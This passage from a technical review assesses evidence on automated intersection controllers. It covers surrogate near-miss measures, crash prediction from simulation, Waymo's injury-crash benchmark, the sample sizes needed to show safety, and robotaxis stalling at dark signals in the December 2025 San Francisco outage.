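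Autoware, an open-source driving program, is a weaker comparison than its 5.31% suggests, because the learned policy had practised at this crossing and Yu and colleagues mention no tuning of Autoware for it. They also assume that the unit has a complete view from above, so the tests give little evidence about detection errors. They don't define a failure, but the reward penalizes both collisions and time-outs, so a failure could be either.

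### One real car and one virtual one

In August 2026 the group published *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, which adds simulations of three Japanese sites and a campus trial. The researchers chose the sites from public accident statistics and rebuilt them from Google Street View:

- In Fukuoka, at a crossing with traffic lights, three lanes going straight merge into two.
- In Hyogo, cars from a ramp join a fast road over a short acceleration lane, without lights.
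- In Tokushima, cars from a side road join the main road at a T-junction without lights.

All three mainly test merging, and none is a four-way crossing without lights. Six of the 20 simulated vehicles were CAVs. Over 2,000 CAV passages, the roadside unit produced the shortest average travel time and the lowest conflict rate (conflicts divided by passages). Cars that ran Autoware separately sometimes yielded to each other repeatedly near the conflict point. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't specify how close two vehicles must come to count as a conflict, so the rates can't be compared with those of other studies.

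For the campus trial at the Institute of Science Tokyo, the researchers mounted a lidar and a computer beside a crossing and connected them to the car by Wi-Fi. When the car was within 25 m of the crossing, this roadside unit took over from the car's own software. Only one car was physical. The second existed in the unit's digital model of the crossing and received commands in the same way. This avoided the danger and cost of running two real cars among pedestrians, but it also meant that the two cars could not collide.

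In the baseline, the unit still sent its detections to the car, but the car's own Autoware software determined how the car responded. A pedestrian then stepped out of a blind spot.

| Measure | Car decides | Roadside unit decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a decision (ms) | 74 | 42 |
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped (m) | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Time spent stopped (s) | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Total time to cross (s) | 15.2 | 12.1 |

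The faster computation can't explain the extra 5.3 m, because even at 50 km/h a car travels less than half a metre in 32 milliseconds. The unit's policy must have braked earlier or harder after the same detection, perhaps because Autoware's settings allow cars to stop closer to people. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

The delay from detection to response was about 179 milliseconds: 29 for perception, 8.5 for transmission, 42 for the decision and 100 for the car to react. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.5 m in that time. The simulations had included only a fixed 50-millisecond delay for transmission and decision. The trial shows that the system works from sensor to steering on real equipment, but it has not been tested in a conflict between two real cars.

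### Measuring near misses

Collisions are so rare in good traffic that 2,000 passages may contain none, so engineers also count near misses as a substitute for crashes. They commonly use three of these "surrogate safety measures".

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. For a car closing in on another at relative speed $v$ with a gap $d$, it is

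$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v}$$

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), as *HERMES* (2026) defines it, is the constant braking that would remove the closing speed before the gap runs out:

$$\text{DRAC}=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines it as the time between the first road user leaving the shared area and the second entering it.

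The three measures can rate the same traffic differently. A car driving at 10 m/s toward a stationary car 20 m ahead has a TTC of 2 seconds and needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m, the TTC is still 2 seconds, but the car needs to brake at 5 m/s², more than the 4.5 m/s² that the robot vehicles in the Colorado Springs simulations could reach.

Suppose one car leaves the shared area after 3.0 seconds and another enters it from the side after 3.4, both at constant speed. The post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.4 seconds, which would alarm most drivers. But the cars were never on a collision course, so the time to collision (TTC) was infinite throughout and neither needed to brake.

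A reservation manager for CAVs plans narrow gaps on purpose. With the smallest buffers that Fajardo and colleagues tested, cars could cross the same tile a few tenths of a second apart. Judged by PET alone, a well-run reservation system would look like a series of near misses. PET measures the time left if something goes wrong, but not how likely that is.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and finds no measure that is valid everywhere. Simple TTC suits cars that follow each other. A two-dimensional version, which checks whether the outlines of two vehicles would meet, also covers crossing paths. PET suits crossings and conflicts with pedestrians, but it is known only once the second road user has arrived, which is too late for a controller to act on it.

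A TTC formula can also give false alarms if it ignores whether cars are approaching or separating. As printed, the reward in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* divides the distance between two cars by the size of their relative velocity in both cases. Two cars that have just passed each other in opposite directions at 10 m/s each and are 10 m apart would have a TTC of 0.5 seconds, although the danger is over. *HERMES* avoids this by computing TTC only for road users that are closing in on each other.

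### How well near misses predict crashes

FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 summary, describes the largest test among these sources, which compared simulated conflicts with insurance claims at 83 urban intersections with traffic lights. The number of conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections (an R² of 0.41). Ordinary crash models based on daily traffic volume did better, explaining 68%, though the simulation covered only the morning peak.

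Simulated conflicts correlated with crashes overall, but conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, did not correlate significantly. The simulation also produced too few of them. These conflicts matter most for controllers that manage intersections without traffic lights.

The study also found about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every real crash. At that ratio, even if all 2,000 CAV passages at the Japanese sites had included a conflict, the expected number of crashes would be 0.1. The ratio varied by type of conflict and came from simulated human drivers, so it is only a rough guide for CAVs.

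Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, asked whether more realistic simulated drivers would help. They simulated five intersections with lights in Leeds, England, in two ways. SUMO used a standard rule-based driver model with its default settings. The other simulator used a network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Liu and colleagues then estimated crashes from the conflicts with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most severe conflicts and extends it to the point where the TTC reaches zero:

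$$R=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

$R$ is the estimated chance that a severe conflict ends in a crash. The method reverses the sign of TTC, so a threshold of $u=-1.5$ selects conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The fit gives $\sigma$, the spread of the values beyond the threshold, and $\xi$, the shape of the curve's tail.

Crash estimates based on the learned drivers' conflicts were in line with the police records. The rule-based drivers' conflicts produced no meaningful estimates, probably because nobody had calibrated the model to these sites. The learned drivers also crashed in the simulation, but those crashes predicted the real number poorly. Liu and colleagues had expected this because crashes are extremely rare in the recordings that such models learn from.

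The estimates depend heavily on the tail's shape, $\xi$. With $u=-1.5$ and $\sigma=0.3$, a $\xi$ of −0.1 gives a crash chance of 0.1% per severe conflict, and a $\xi$ of 0.1 gives 1.7%, about 18 times as much. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that assumptions about the tail's shape are strong and hard to check. It treats near-miss measures as reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for calculating absolute risk. According to *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), researchers also disagree about how to judge the measures, because near misses and crashes may be different kinds of event.

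The Leeds result casts doubt on most of the intersection studies, because they simulate human drivers with simple rules like the ones that failed there. Their conflict counts can still be useful for ranking controllers on identical traffic, but are a poor basis for estimating how often real cars would crash.

### How Waymo measures its driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars all use the same software, but each one relies on its own sensors, obeys lights and signs like a human driver, and treats other vehicles as traffic. The cars do not use a shared learned policy to coordinate their crossing order. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about single automated cars at ordinary intersections, not about crossings without lights.

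Waymo compares its rate of injury crashes with a human benchmark. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, while human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. The next table shows the number of injury crashes over that distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
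|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| All types, calculated from the rates | about 1,023 | about 182 |

Intersections account for almost half of the crashes avoided. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, because with 15 crashes the 95% range for the underlying number is about 8 to 25, and even 25 is 94% below the benchmark.

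The benchmark is less certain than the count because it comes from police reports, which miss many minor crashes. Waymo therefore raises it, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, but the reduction at intersections would still be about 95%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters a lot because the benchmark ranges from 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

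Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crashes come from federally required reports, and the company publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the calculation. According to Waymo, an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The company now has nearly five times as many miles.

Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet without a single death. But Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about three in this combined category, against 58 expected.

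### How many crossings a test would need

Traffic engineers usually give an intersection's crash rate per million vehicles that enter it. Waymo's benchmark is per mile, but it can stand in for such a rate with an assumption about how many intersections a car crosses in a mile. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections in 271.3 million miles, or 1.49 per million miles. If a car crosses $k$ intersections per mile, the rule of three gives the number of crash-free crossings needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a controller is at least as safe:

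$$n\approx\frac{3k}{1.49\times10^{-6}}$$

| Intersections per mile | Human injury crashes per million crossings | Crash-free crossings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 4 million |
| 5 | 0.30 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.15 | 20 million |

A crossing here means one vehicle passing through one intersection. The next table compares several controllers' tests with the middle figure of 10 million.

| Controller | Vehicle crossings in the test | How many times larger the test would need to be |
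|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 500 | 20,000 |
| Roadside unit, three Japanese sites | 2,000 CAV passages | 5,000 |
| SIGN-MAPPO, main test | 4,050 | 2,500 |
| D-HAL, high volume | 25,000 | 400 |
| Roadside unit, three cars controlled | 30,000 | 330 |
| DSIP, all settings together | at most 1.2 million | 8 |

Only DSIP comes close, but its count of zero warnings may not cover conflicts between crossing vehicles. Two other controllers would fail even in a larger test if their collision rates stayed the same. In the main test of SIGN-MAPPO, four of 4,050 vehicles collided, or almost 1,000 per million, compared with 0.3 injury crashes per million for human drivers. The three-car roadside unit had two failures in 30,000 controlled crossings, or 67 per million.

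This comparison overstates the gap between the controllers and human drivers, because the human figure includes only crashes with injuries, while a simulator may record a light touch or even a narrow gap as a collision. The test scenes may also contain more conflicts than ordinary driving. Even if the human rate for all crashes were five times the injury rate, a test would still need 2 million collision-free crossings, and SIGN-MAPPO's rate would be more than 600 times the human one.

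Simulating 10 million crossings is possible. It would take about 1,100 hours of simulated traffic at D-HAL's high volume of 9,000 vehicles an hour. The learned drivers in the Leeds study needed 10 hours of computing per simulated hour, so at that speed the test would take a single machine more than a year. Interpreting a result with no crashes would be harder, because simulated crashes predicted real ones poorly even with the learned drivers.

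### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars had stopped mid-ride and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee for confirmation and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion. First come, first served has the same backlog problem near capacity.

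Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Few problems arose until about 5 p.m., when requests rose sharply, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

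City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The authority also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is evidently the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

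Waymo's main safety measure would have missed all this, because a car standing still at a dark crossing adds no injury crash. Near-miss measures would also have shown little. The stop ratio would hardly have changed, because every car is supposed to stop at a four-way stop, and a two-second stop counts the same as a ten-minute one. The passing ratio would depend on the time limit. Under Fang and colleagues' 60-second limit, every two-minute stop at a crossing would count as a failure, but with a limit of several hours nearly all the cars would have got across.

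Measuring delay would have revealed the problem if it covered every vehicle, including the buses and fire engines stuck behind the stopped cars. An average could still hide the worst delays, so the longest delay matters too. The regulator's count of stops lasting two minutes or more measured the problem most directly, though it doesn't show how many other vehicles each stop held up. Waymo representatives declined to say at the hearing how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

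In the simulated blackout in Colorado Springs, by contrast, no congestion formed at the crossing when half the cars were robot vehicles. Those vehicles followed a rule for taking turns and didn't need anyone's permission. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about an outage, so the cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This removes the queue, but also a human check the company had introduced as a precaution.

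A crossing run by a roadside unit would face a similar risk, because a power cut could disable the unit. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so a backup that relies on remote staff could fail at the same time. In the Tokyo system, the car's own software drives until the unit takes over, but the campus trial did not test what happens if the unit fails while steering a car through the crossing.
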